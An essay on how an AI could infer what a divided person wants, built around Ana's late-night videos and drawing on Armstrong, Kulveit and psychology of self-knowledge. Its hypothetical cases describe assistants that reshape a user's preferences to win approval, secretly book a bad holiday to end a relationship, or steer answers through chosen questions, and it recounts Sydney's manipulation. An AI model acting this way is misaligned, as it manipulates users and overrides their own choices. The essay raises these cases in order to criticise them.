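When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would help the observer choose between pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any such program also gives us the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A few more instructions can then build the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair from the policy. So each of these is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits, in any programming language that can express the few operations involved briefly. Adding the program's running time to the measure doesn't help. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function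 and the greedy pair has about the simplest possible planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair a thoughtful person would endorse is much more complex than these, though they call this a conjecture and do not prove it. The pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on who is judging. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

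The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. Ana's behaviour is complicated, so a realistic account of what she wants and how she falls short could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. If it is, simplicity would rule out some of the sillier pairs. The argument may also apply too widely. We could describe the history of the universe with a "law" that just lists every event, and few people think this stops physicists from finding better laws.

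But the mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, which add very little to the program. Even that may matter, since under the usual simplicity prior every extra bit halves a theory's probability, and ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. This would help if we knew which version was the original, but neither her brother's account of Ana nor her friend's is the one with the minus signs added. One account might be shorter in a particular programming language, but the assistant can't learn anything about Ana from that, because the difference comes from the choice of language.

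### Testing someone instead of watching

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related limit that does not involve strange planners. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of the results, and an observer sees only the choices.

Suppose an evening of videos leaves Ana rested 40% of the time, but she also remembers half of the bad evenings as restful. She then remembers 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 of her evenings as restful, so she comes to believe that videos work 70% of the time. An unbiased person for whom videos do work 70% of the time would make each choice with the same probability as Ana. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the actions can do no better than guess which of the two users they are watching, however long they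 watch.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because she discounts bad results more heavily the surer she is. With enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two users apart to any desired accuracy. The method can fail for someone whose misperception stays the same whatever she believes, and they leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

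Ana might object to an assistant that spoils her evenings to find out whether she notices. The positive result also depends on starting with just two candidates and knowing how each would respond to failure. It therefore doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would behave in every state, including states an experimenter might create. Experiments help a great deal once someone has narrowed the list of candidates.

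### Looking inside the brain

Two programs can behave identically and work differently inside, so an observer who could read Ana's brain might do better than one who reads her phone records. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who holds a full house, must call or fold against Bob, and calls. Perhaps she wants money and infers from the cards that Bob very probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. In the first Alice's program, a variable estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and she calls if it is above one half. In the second's, the variable estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour, and she calls if it is below one half.

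Reading the code would distinguish the two only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nothing in a brain is labelled. A researcher could find a signal in Ana's ventral striatum that rises with the value of the videos at 11.30, as scanning studies would predict. Her brother would call it the impulse, and her friend would call it her need for rest. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Armstrong's return to the theorem in *Learning human preferences* (2020), guessed that even a perfect model of a brain wouldn't help without a further function that takes the model and returns beliefs, preferences and biases.

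Brain data can still rule out some descriptions of the parts, but only once we have some agreement about what the signals mean, and that agreement has to come from outside the data. If Ana's 11.30 request came from the habit system, for example, it would be hard to attribute it to a need for rest that finds ways around obstacles.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what counts as a person's preference or as roughly rational behaviour, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. People must already use such assumptions, or we couldn't agree as often as we do about what others want. In a later post, Armstrong argues that the theorem is neither irrelevant nor a case for radical scepticism. He expects that any quantity an AI can easily extract from behaviour will mix preferences, beliefs and biases. So if software sorted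 Ana's year of records into two neat clusters, that would be no reason to think the clusters were two parts of her.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as a clear case of bias, and add a few general principles, such as that people are at least weakly rational. These let the AI use psychology papers, novels and other writing about what people want. Without them, it could treat all that writing as mere behaviour, as one might discount a dishonest politician's speech. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. For example, being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste, and moral feelings about purity use some of the same mechanisms as disgust.

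Language models give the optimistic scenario some support, since they can sensibly discuss whether a request is a lapse or a considered wish. But they learned from a great many human labels, and their competence on clear cases is only weak evidence about Ana's case, where people who know her disagree.

Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The two probably contain different biases, so the differences could help separate bias from preference with fewer assumptions. Ana's approval in the morning would count in favour of the block. Her brother would accept that evidence, but her friend would say it shows only how well she has learned her mother's rule. To use approval as a correction, the assistant has to assume that approval is closer to what Ana wants than her behaviour is.

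Engineers constantly make assumptions like this, though they don't always describe them as normative. Boltzmann rationality, for example, treats a person's more frequent choice as the better one for her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person has one reward function and that only the number of steps she plans ahead varies. Models with limited planning fit people's choices better in laboratory tasks, which is evidence for this assumption. Applied to Ana, it would most naturally describe someone who at six looks ahead to the morning and at 11.30 looks no further than the next video. This is her brother's account, and the software would have reached it largely because the single reward function was built in. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that a person's policy stays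 fixed and infers rewards from someone who is still learning, but it still needs assumptions about how she learns.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids specifying a planner. It trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the person was pursuing, so that the model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The model did nearly as well as possible on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards from very bad demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. This gets round the theorem, but only by adding the missing information as labels. An engineer can label a robot task because she chose it, but nobody can write down the true reward for Ana's evening without first choosing between her brother and her friend. The method also requires the people it serves to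 behave like the people it learned from.

The assumptions also have to be fairly accurate. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and a result by Hong and colleagues that in some settings very small errors in the model can produce very large ones in the inferred rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which slightly confusing what someone wants as a means with what she wants as an end is enough to cause severe misalignment. An assistant that thought Ana valued the block for itself, rather than as a way to sleep, might keep her phone locked all day. Beliefs face the same difficulty, since *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour only partly determines an agent's picture of the world.

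### Relying on how people read one another

People work out what others want without solving any of this, and an AI could perhaps learn to copy that ability, which psychologists call theory of mind. Armstrong takes the idea seriously but thinks it may run into the same problem. Much of our understanding of others comes from projecting our own wants and beliefs onto them, and the brain processes that do this may be as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are. An AI trying to identify those processes from behaviour would already need to know what it was looking for.

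Even an AI that perfectly copied how humans read people would inherit their disagreements. Ana's brother and friend disagree about her, though both have a working theory of mind and each can see the other's point. Copying the human reading is a good policy when nearly everybody shares it, as they do for most of what people ask of an assistant. But people often disagree about how to read someone who is divided against herself.

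This might be because there is no hidden fact for the readings to get right. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* defends a version of this view, in which human values appear only at one level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI that could predict Ana neuron by neuron would not need the idea that she wants to sleep. To find wants in her, it would have to describe her as people do, by attributing beliefs and aims to her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and the post adds that it is a family of ways of modelling people. If so, Ana has preferences only relative to a model of her, and her brother and her friend are using different models.

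A commenter objected that different brains presumably encode the world differently, yet travellers learn the values of people in other countries quite well. The post's author replied that people can agree on every ordinary case and still disagree greatly about new ones. Today, someone who cares about being healthy and someone who cares about keeping her organs as they are would make the same choices, but the first might be happy to become a cyborg and the second would not.

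Preferences can be relative to a model without every model being equally good. The anti-greedy account, on which Ana always does what she least wants, makes nonsense of everything she says about herself, and no one who used it could advise her or make her a promise. We can reject it on those grounds, but they depend on what we need a description of a person for, and someone has to decide which needs count. Armstrong gets round the theorem by starting from comparisons that people make inside their own mental models. This would give Ana's description of herself a special standing, and the number of parts in it would matter a great deal if the parts then had to vote. But at six she may well describe herself as her brother does, and at 11.30 as her friend does.

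## What an AI could be aligned with in a divided person

Even if Ana's brother and her friend agreed on what her parts are, the assistant would still need to decide how to use that knowledge. It could act on whatever she ends up deciding, look after each part separately, model her as a whole and use that to decide, or try to do what she wants and work out for itself what that means. Researchers often leave this choice implicit.

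### Whether Ana is aligned with herself

Alignment is a relation between an AI and a person, as Kulveit and Hadshar point out, so what it involves depends on the person as well as the AI. They ask whether this relation is reflexive. A relation is reflexive if everything stands in it to itself, as with "is the same height as" but not "is taller than." Ana is self-aligned if she stands to herself as the AI is meant to stand to her.

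The answer depends on what alignment means. Some researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. At six Ana tries to correct what she will do later, and at 11.30 she undoes the correction, so by this standard she is not self-aligned. She also fails if alignment means doing what the person will approve of, because she regrets the videos at seven the next morning. If it means acting on the output of her aggregation rule, she passes, but so does everyone, since whatever a person does is the output of their rule. Kulveit and Hadshar think that under most existing proposals people either are not self-aligned or it is unclear whether they are, and that this is a reason to doubt the proposals.

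An AI could still serve someone who fails to serve herself, just as a doctor can look after a patient who neglects herself. But Ana's failure means that engineers have to define "what Ana wants". In the comments on Kulveit and Hadshar's post, Sotala resisted a proposal to rename their subject "the self-alignment problem", because the new name would suggest that the problem was how people could align with themselves. The question here is what an AI should do for people who haven't managed that.

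### Two lists of targets

Kulveit and Hadshar sort existing proposals into three classes. Five years earlier, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit had listed four senses of alignment, and the two lists only partly match:

| What the AI aligns with | Kulveit, 2018 | Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The output of the person's own aggregation | Two senses: with and without asking her questions | One class: alignment "at the boundary" |
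| The parts' separate wants | Not listed | One class |
| A model of the whole person | One sense | One class |
| An indirect instruction, such as "try to do what she wants you to do" | One sense | Not listed |

The 2023 list doesn't include the indirect instruction, but Kulveit and Hadshar criticize something close to it, a "shell game" in which people assume that an aligned AI will know how to handle inner conflict, so nobody has to explain how.

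### Acting on what she decides

An assistant that aligns with the output of Ana's rule blocks the app at six and unblocks it at 11.30. It needs no theory of her parts, which is an advantage because her behaviour reveals so little about them. But a decision doesn't show the wants it overrode, so at 11.30 the assistant acts exactly as it would if she had no wish to sleep.

Kulveit and Hadshar also doubt that this kind of alignment is stable. An assistant that learns from Ana's approval does better if it can predict her, and to predict her well it will have to learn something like her parts and her rule. It could then get more approval by changing them. In the invented figures used earlier, if it cut the sleep part's weight to 0.1 all day, the app would win by 3.6 to 0.5 at six as well as at 11.30. Ana would stop setting blocks and might well stop complaining in the morning, and the assistant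 would always have done what she decided.

In their example, someone asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant notices that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the user's attention, and that the user would probably work more, at least for a while, if they stopped caring about these things. It may understand that the user doesn't "really" want this, but the user asked for productivity, so it goes ahead.

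We could reply that the user would have refused if the assistant had asked first. But afterwards, having lost interest in their friends, they might be quite pleased. So anyone who chooses this target has to say which version of the person decides. The obvious choice is the version the AI hasn't tampered with, but Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests that we can't say what counts as tampering without first choosing a decomposition.

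### Asking her

Kulveit's 2018 list includes an AI that asks questions as a separate case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the AI starts out unsure of a person's rewards and learns about them by interacting with her. A question can strengthen one part of her before the rule combines the parts, even though asking seems respectful.

In Ana's case, sleep wins once the sleep part's weight passes 4/9, or about 0.44. At 11.30 the weight is 0.3. A question that mentions her eight o'clock meeting might raise it above that threshold, while a question that names the next episode would not. An assistant that had learned this could steer her to either answer without telling her anything false. Kulveit concludes that if a person is not self-aligned, the results of asking could be quite arbitrary and the AI has a lot of power to manipulate them.

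Never asking doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI can still act to draw a reaction from one part, as the cheerful notification at 11.15 does. Its developers could restrict it to the same plain wording at the same hour each night. That would stop it from steering Ana from night to night, but the wording and the hour would still favour one part, and the developers would have chosen which.

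Kulveit adds that inner conflict can lead to inaction, including a failure to approve or disapprove of anything. If Ana ignores the question and sits holding her phone, the assistant may learn nothing from the evenings when she is most divided.

### Serving each part

The assistant could serve the parts directly instead of following Ana's rule. In one version, it learns what the parts want and replaces her rule with one that uses more computing power, much as a committee might replace a quick majority vote with a negotiation. A more cautious assistant would make only Pareto improvements, changes that help at least one part and harm none.

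For Ana, the assistant might suggest watching videos for an hour at nine and blocking them from eleven. If the video part is as happy with videos at nine as at 11.30, it gets its 4 points and the sleep part gets its 5, whereas each of her own decisions left one part with nothing. A sensible friend would suggest much the same, though Ana didn't mention this option in either request.

Kulveit and Hadshar object that serving the parts can conflict with how the person combines them. They imagine a user who asks an assistant to choose a nice place for a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that only a fear of living alone keeps the user in the relationship, that staying with a friend would cure the fear, and that the user secretly wants a less selfish partner. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel that will end the relationship.

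Much of what is repellent here is the secrecy. An assistant that openly said the user seemed unhappy would be doing what friends do. The booking also isn't a Pareto improvement if any part of the user is still attached to the partner. But the objection still holds after granting both points, because the AI has replaced the user's way of combining fear, affection and resentment with one the user never adopted, based on a simulation the user can't check. If Ana's assistant treated her friend's account of her the same way, it might ignore the app and start turning down favours on her behalf.

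### Modelling the whole person

An AI with enough capacity could learn all of Ana at once, including her parts, her rule and her beliefs about the world. Kulveit and Hadshar think that this is roughly what happens by default when developers ignore the problem, and that large language models already do something similar. An accurate model of Ana would lift the block tonight, because Ana would lift it herself.

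It is less clear what the AI should do once it has the model. Kulveit and Hadshars' guess is that in most cases developers would let the model think longer and better than she can, and the outcome might then drift for several reasons:

- The parts may not benefit equally from extra computation. It is easy to count hours of sleep and hard to say what the videos do for Ana, so more thinking might help the sleep part more.
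- The balance between parts can change even if they all improve at the same rate. Two players with limited foresight may cooperate for a long time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose length they know. If both can reason backwards from the last round, the standard analysis has them defect from the start.
- The model may have favoured whatever was easiest to represent in the first place.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with Filan, Kulveit compared an AI that has learned someone's conflicting wants to a person growing up. People come to see some of their childhood wants as foolish and drop them from what he called the ruling coalition. The AI might do the same as it became more intelligent, and nobody knows which wants it would drop. He also said that one part can take over as a dictator, which typically isn't great for people. His 2018 post raises another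 risk, that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a mind that someone could mistreat.

### Telling the AI to work it out

The instruction "try to do what she wants you to do" leaves the interpretation to the AI. If Ana's assistant begins by serving the part of her that wants to sleep, and asks that part whom to serve, the answer will be to carry on and keep the block. If it begins with the part that wants videos, the answer will be to carry on and lift the block. Each arrangement is a fixed point, meaning that the procedure returns it unchanged. Kulveit doubts that there is always just one. If there are several, the starting point decides the outcome, and the AI has the same arbitrary power as when it chooses the questions. He also finds it much harder to see how anyone would establish that a system is really trying to do what the person wants.

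Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2023 post, was not worried by this. There are many ways to model people as having preferences, so he expects several stable outcomes, and he suspects that any process said to have only one has been biased toward it. He wrote that plenty of the outcomes are good, and that people only need a reasoning process they can trust by their own standards. Kulveit replied that he was less concerned about the number of stable outcomes than about people setting up a process they don't understand. He would roughly trust humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful GPT models that deliberated about how to train the next one.

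Steiner is probably right about Ana's evening, because she could live with either outcome. Kulveit's concern matters more as AI systems gain the power to change what people want.

### Why developers need to name the target

In 2023 Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a clear case of misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted to stay married but also wanted a shocking story, which he got. Microsoft, too, wanted both an engaging chatbot and a harmless one. They argue that if nobody has said how an AI should deal with divided people, we can read almost any behaviour as aligned with something, though they don't claim that Sydney was clever enough to be serving any of these wants on purpose.

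Such readings are easy to make up afterwards, which is a good reason to choose the target beforehand. Kulveit and Hadshar found no existing proposal that was both close to satisfactory and precise enough to use as a training objective.

### Three replies

A commenter on Kulveit's 2018 post thought that dividing the mind into agents, each with its own utility function, would be an advantage. The commenter argued that aligning with a collection of agents is not too hard if we can find a reasonable way to divide utility fairly between them. This would turn the problem into a familiar one about groups. But it assumes that the parts are agents and that the AI can identify them, and both assumptions looked doubtful in Ana's case. Kulveit and Hadshar also think that bargaining between parts could turn out badly. Where the parts agree, though, the choice of division hardly matters, and Kulveit expects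 them to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death.

Another commenter, avturchin, proposed giving up on learning human values and returning to "do what I said", plus a ban on doing damage, because death, bodily harm and the destruction of civilisation are simpler to describe than a good life. Kulveit answered that doing what someone said is roughly alignment with the output of their rule, and that understanding their words already takes a fairly complex model of them. Since almost any action risks some damage, a strict ban could also mean that the AI does nothing. Matthew Opitz added that people already disagree about what counts as bodily harm, for example in cosmetic surgery.

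Avturchin replied that a home robot with a very large training set would know which outcomes are bad in almost all situations. That may be true, but the rule fits Ana's case poorly. One late night does her no significant harm, but two hundred might, and the assistant receives the requests one at a time.

A third commenter, baturinsky, argued that thinking and arguing about values is part of what people value, so an AI should leave such decisions to people as a goal in itself and not only as a means to getting them right. This would rule out the productivity assistant and the holiday booking, which the other two replies don't clearly do. On this view, Ana's assistant should hand the decision back to her, perhaps with a reminder of what she asked for at six. The argument leaves open whether it should do so at six or at 11.30, and the timing may determine what she decides.

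### What present assistants aim at

OpenAI's stated aim is closest to the output of Ana's rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a framework that gives priority to user and developer control within fixed boundaries and lets users and developers override most of its guidelines. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, still lists following instructions and respecting users' freedom among the framework's purposes. Under OpenAI's rule for conflicting instructions, as reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Ana gets her app.

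In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic rejects "naive instruction-following" and asks for care about users' deeper interests and intentions. This is closer to the indirect instruction. Anthropic allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Ana has said she wants to sleep, which counts in favour of the block. But Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it leaves the balance to Claude's judgement, so two careful readers could reach opposite answers in Ana's case.

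A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reported that a number of people prefer OpenAI's approach for safety reasons, because they fear that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert human oversight for the greater good. A similar concern applies on a smaller scale to Ana's evening, though their argument isn't about inner conflict. An assistant that cares about her sleep has a reason to refuse her that an assistant that only follows instructions lacks.

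Both companies' assistants learn what a user wants mainly from what she types. Kulveit warned in 2018 that the part of the mind that produces speech may be only one of several.

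## Whether the part that talks speaks for the whole person

When Ana tells her assistant to lift the block, the words come from her verbal self, the processes that produce her spoken and written accounts of what she wants and why. Those processes may have limited access to the rest of her. But an assistant that sets her words aside has to act on someone's guess about her, and there is a reasonable argument that it should never do so.

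### Accuracy and authority

The argument that the assistant should take Ana's word as final has three premises. Ana knows what she wants better than anyone else. Telling people what she wants is her main way of controlling what they do for her. Anyone who acts against her stated wishes when she is sober and well informed treats her as less than a competent adult.

The premise about knowledge concerns whether her reports are accurate, while the premises about control and respect concern whether they are binding. Those two could hold even if she were often wrong about herself. For example, a patient might refuse an operation and say that she doesn't trust the surgeon, when she is really terrified of the anaesthetic. Her explanation is wrong, but the surgeon still may not operate. Accurate reports aren't always binding either. A man who truthfully tells a friend that he is longing for a cigarette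 hasn't asked the friend to give him one.

At 11.30 Ana can give an instruction ("Lift the block"), report a want ("I want to watch something") or offer a reason ("I've had a hard day"). Experiments on self-knowledge mostly test the reasons people give, so they could discredit her account of why she wants the app without discrediting the instruction. The premises about control and respect imply that the assistant should listen to Ana and not to her brother, but they don't imply which of her two instructions it should follow.

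### What people know about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

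In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things, including a detergent. Learning the relevant pairs raised the rate of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

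Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. This works only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They cited an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

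If a notification at 11.15 makes Ana want the app, she will probably say she wants it because she has had a hard day. Hard days can make people want to watch videos, so on some evenings her explanation will be correct.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what had influenced them, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They added that this attempt to bias the selection had largely failed, since their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Other psychologists reanalysed a related experiment of Nisbett's and found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them.

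Ben Newell and David Shanks, in a critical review of research on unconscious influences (2014), argued that any test of what people know should be reliable, sensitive, immediate and relevant to what drove the behaviour. They doubted that the stocking study met the relevance requirement. Shoppers probably looked along the row and compared each pair with the best so far. If the pairs seemed equal and a shopper settled on the latest, she chose it through that comparison, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. She would be right to say that position had not swayed her. *Telling More Than We Can Know* itself suggests that shoppers may hold off choosing the garments they see first. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that introspection was only ever supposed to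 give access to the deciding.

These replies work well against the stocking experiment but less well against the cord experiment. Maier asked his question immediately, the hint was in plain view, and people still credited the wrong one. Still, nobody in either experiment was wrong about which stockings they had picked or how they had joined the cords. To cast doubt on Ana's instruction as well as her reasons, an experiment would have to show that people can be wrong about what they chose.

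### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it.

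People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure, including interviews afterwards. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Their reasons for the swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile that the face in their hand did not have. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that later interviews ruled out people having noticed but been afraid to say so. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

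Most people care little which of two strangers is prettier, so they can easily lose track of their choice. They are better at noticing a reversal when the choice matters to them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises a later study of moral attitudes in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some of those who didn't notice argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Ana would certainly notice if the assistant locked her phone and told her that she had just asked for it, but she might not notice a small change in its record of why she wanted the block.

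Such errors can also last. Wu cites experiments in which people went on to prefer the faces they had wrongly been told they chose, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. So if an assistant told Ana, "You said you wanted to cut down on videos because they make you anxious," when she had said only that they kept her up, she might accept the reason, elaborate on it, and come to hold it. An assistant that remembers what its user said can influence her this way even if its developers don't intend it, but quoting her exact words would prevent most of this influence.

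### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes an explanation for such mistakes in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). In his theory, people work out what they themselves think and want with the same faculty they use to work out what others think and want. This faculty cannot inspect a decision or a judgement directly, so it relies on whatever reaches consciousness in sensory form, such as feelings, mental images and inner speech, and on the person's behaviour and circumstances. Ana hears herself think "just one episode", sees the phone in her hand, and infers that she wants to watch. The inference is so quick that it feels like looking inward.

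The theory fits the card trick well. Someone holding a photograph who is asked "Why did you choose her?" has good evidence of having chosen it, and so concludes that they did. But a defender of introspection can reply that people have direct access to some of their decisions and rely on interpretation only when that access fails or they forget. Choice blindness can't settle this disagreement, because it shows what people do once they have lost track of a choice and is little evidence of what they know while making it.

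If Carruthers is right, Ana's advantage over her brother is that she has more evidence. She hears her own inner speech, feels her own tiredness and has been present for all her evenings. So the premise about knowledge is true for most of what she asks, but she can still make a particular mistake that a good friend might catch. This doesn't give the assistant an advantage, since it is also interpreting her, usually from much less evidence.

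### Whose values the narrator reports

In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit worries that the verbal self may also be biased in a particular direction. He thinks much of what the conscious self does is deal with other people and justify the person's behaviour to them. He borrows the image of a rider on an elephant, where the rider is the conscious part that talks and the elephant is everything else. If the rider spends its time keeping track of social rules, an AI that learns values by talking to it will learn mostly the norms of the person's society and the ideas that spread well there. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga proposed a related idea, the left-hemisphere "interpreter", after studying split-brain patients.

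Kulveit adds that what looks like someone's own preference may often be a preference for wanting what other people would find acceptable, based on an internal simulation of those people. If Ana's friend is right about where her bedtime came from, then when an assistant asks Ana at six what she values, her answer will reflect her mother's preferences. Kulveit suggests studying several closely connected people together, because this may make it easier to separate what one of them wants from what she imagines the others want. For Ana, this would mean letting an assistant study her family, which she might well refuse.

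His account predicts that people's reasons will lean toward whatever sounds respectable. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives it some support. People said they wanted help with emails for reasons such as quality and personalisation, but these reasons did not predict which emails they preferred help with. They also underestimated how much the effort of writing mattered. One explanation the paper suggests is that admitting to wanting less effort sounds unprofessional. Another, unrelated to norms, is that emails that take a lot of effort may feel routine, so people overlook the effort.

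Ana's evening is a problem for the simplest version of Kulveit's worry, because her verbal self typed both requests. If it only passed on social rules, it would never have asked for the app. It behaves more like a channel for whichever part of her is stronger at the time. The influence of social rules is easier to see in the reasons she gives. At 11.30 she is more likely to write that she needs to unwind than that she wants to watch the next episode. An assistant that shares Kulveit's worry should therefore discount her reasons more than her requests.

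The AI should also be careful about treating norms as foreign to Ana. She learned from other people to keep promises and not shout at her brother, and an AI that disregarded everything she had learned this way would serve someone she would not recognise. One reason against the bedtime rule might be that she follows it out of shame and would drop it if she thought it over. That reason depends on what she endorses on reflection, not on where the rule came from.

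### What typed preferences and ratings predict

AI developers learn from both what people type and how they rate answers, so it matters how well the two agree. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data from 1,396 people who first scored how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models, usually seeing up to four answers to the same question. The data date from late 2023, but the study tests the raters rather than the models.

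Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to high ratings. Answers that were one standard deviation longer (a typical difference between answers to the same question) were rated 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after accounting for the other features and the model that wrote them. Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings for it. The result depended on how the quality was measured. When they used features of the text, such as counting numbers and names as a sign of factuality, stated priorities made almost no difference. When they used other participants' impressions of each model, people who valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that others found strong in it.

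People's specific requests were more informative. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their scores for the seven qualities did not predict this at all. So self-reports can be useful when they are specific: "I care about factual answers" is too general to predict much about how someone will judge a particular page of text, while "make it shorter" predicts quite a lot. By the same reasoning, the assistant would learn little about what to do at 11.30 from Ana's "I value my health", but a great deal from her "block the video app after 11 pm".

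In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI could better predict people's choices from their written instructions or from their earlier choices, with money at stake. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants then made their own choices in 13 similar pairs. An AI predicted 74% of these correctly from a participant's earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions alone, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

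Much of the gap arose because people find it hard to write down what they want. Instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task predicted choices about as well as the choice data did. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When participants had to pick which AI would decide for them, they picked the more accurate one hardly more often than chance, so asking people whether to trust their words or their behaviour is not a reliable way to decide between them.

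Ellis and Huang treat a person's later choices as the truth, which is reasonable for lotteries, but for Ana it would decide in advance which part of her to serve. An assistant trained on her late-night choices would correctly predict that she will want the app. One that followed her written instructions would score lower, though it might serve her better. Engagement data have the same problem, because they record what people do when something holds their attention. When instructions and past choices conflicted, the Claude model that Ellis and Huang tested was more likely than the GPT model to follow the instructions, so developers have already given different answers, perhaps without meaning to.

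Ratings also involve the verbal self, because a rater has to read, judge and answer a question. Wu ran a version of the card trick on 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI answers. On 200 occasions, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to 9% of the swaps. In 21% their reasons came from the substituted answer, in 34.5% from the answer they had originally chosen, and in the remaining 35.5% the reasons were too vague to trace.

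Wu takes this as a warning about training on human ratings. He also found that swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels in a training set halved the strength of the signal that a reward model learned, while its accuracy on the usual test barely changed. But a real rating platform records the choice when the rater makes it, before anyone could swap it, so the trick does not show that the recorded choices were wrong. It casts doubt on the explanations, so developers who collect written reasons alongside ratings should be warier of the reasons. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more worrying for the ratings. Language models classified people's reasons, though Wu checked the classifications by hand.

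### Signals from parts that cannot speak

Tiredness, fear and pain can affect what a person does without the part of her that talks being aware of them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people agreed to a second round of electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for continuing sweated less during the shocks and learned better than those given a good reason, as though the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In the studies of this kind that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's bodies or behaviour usually changed more clearly than their reports did.

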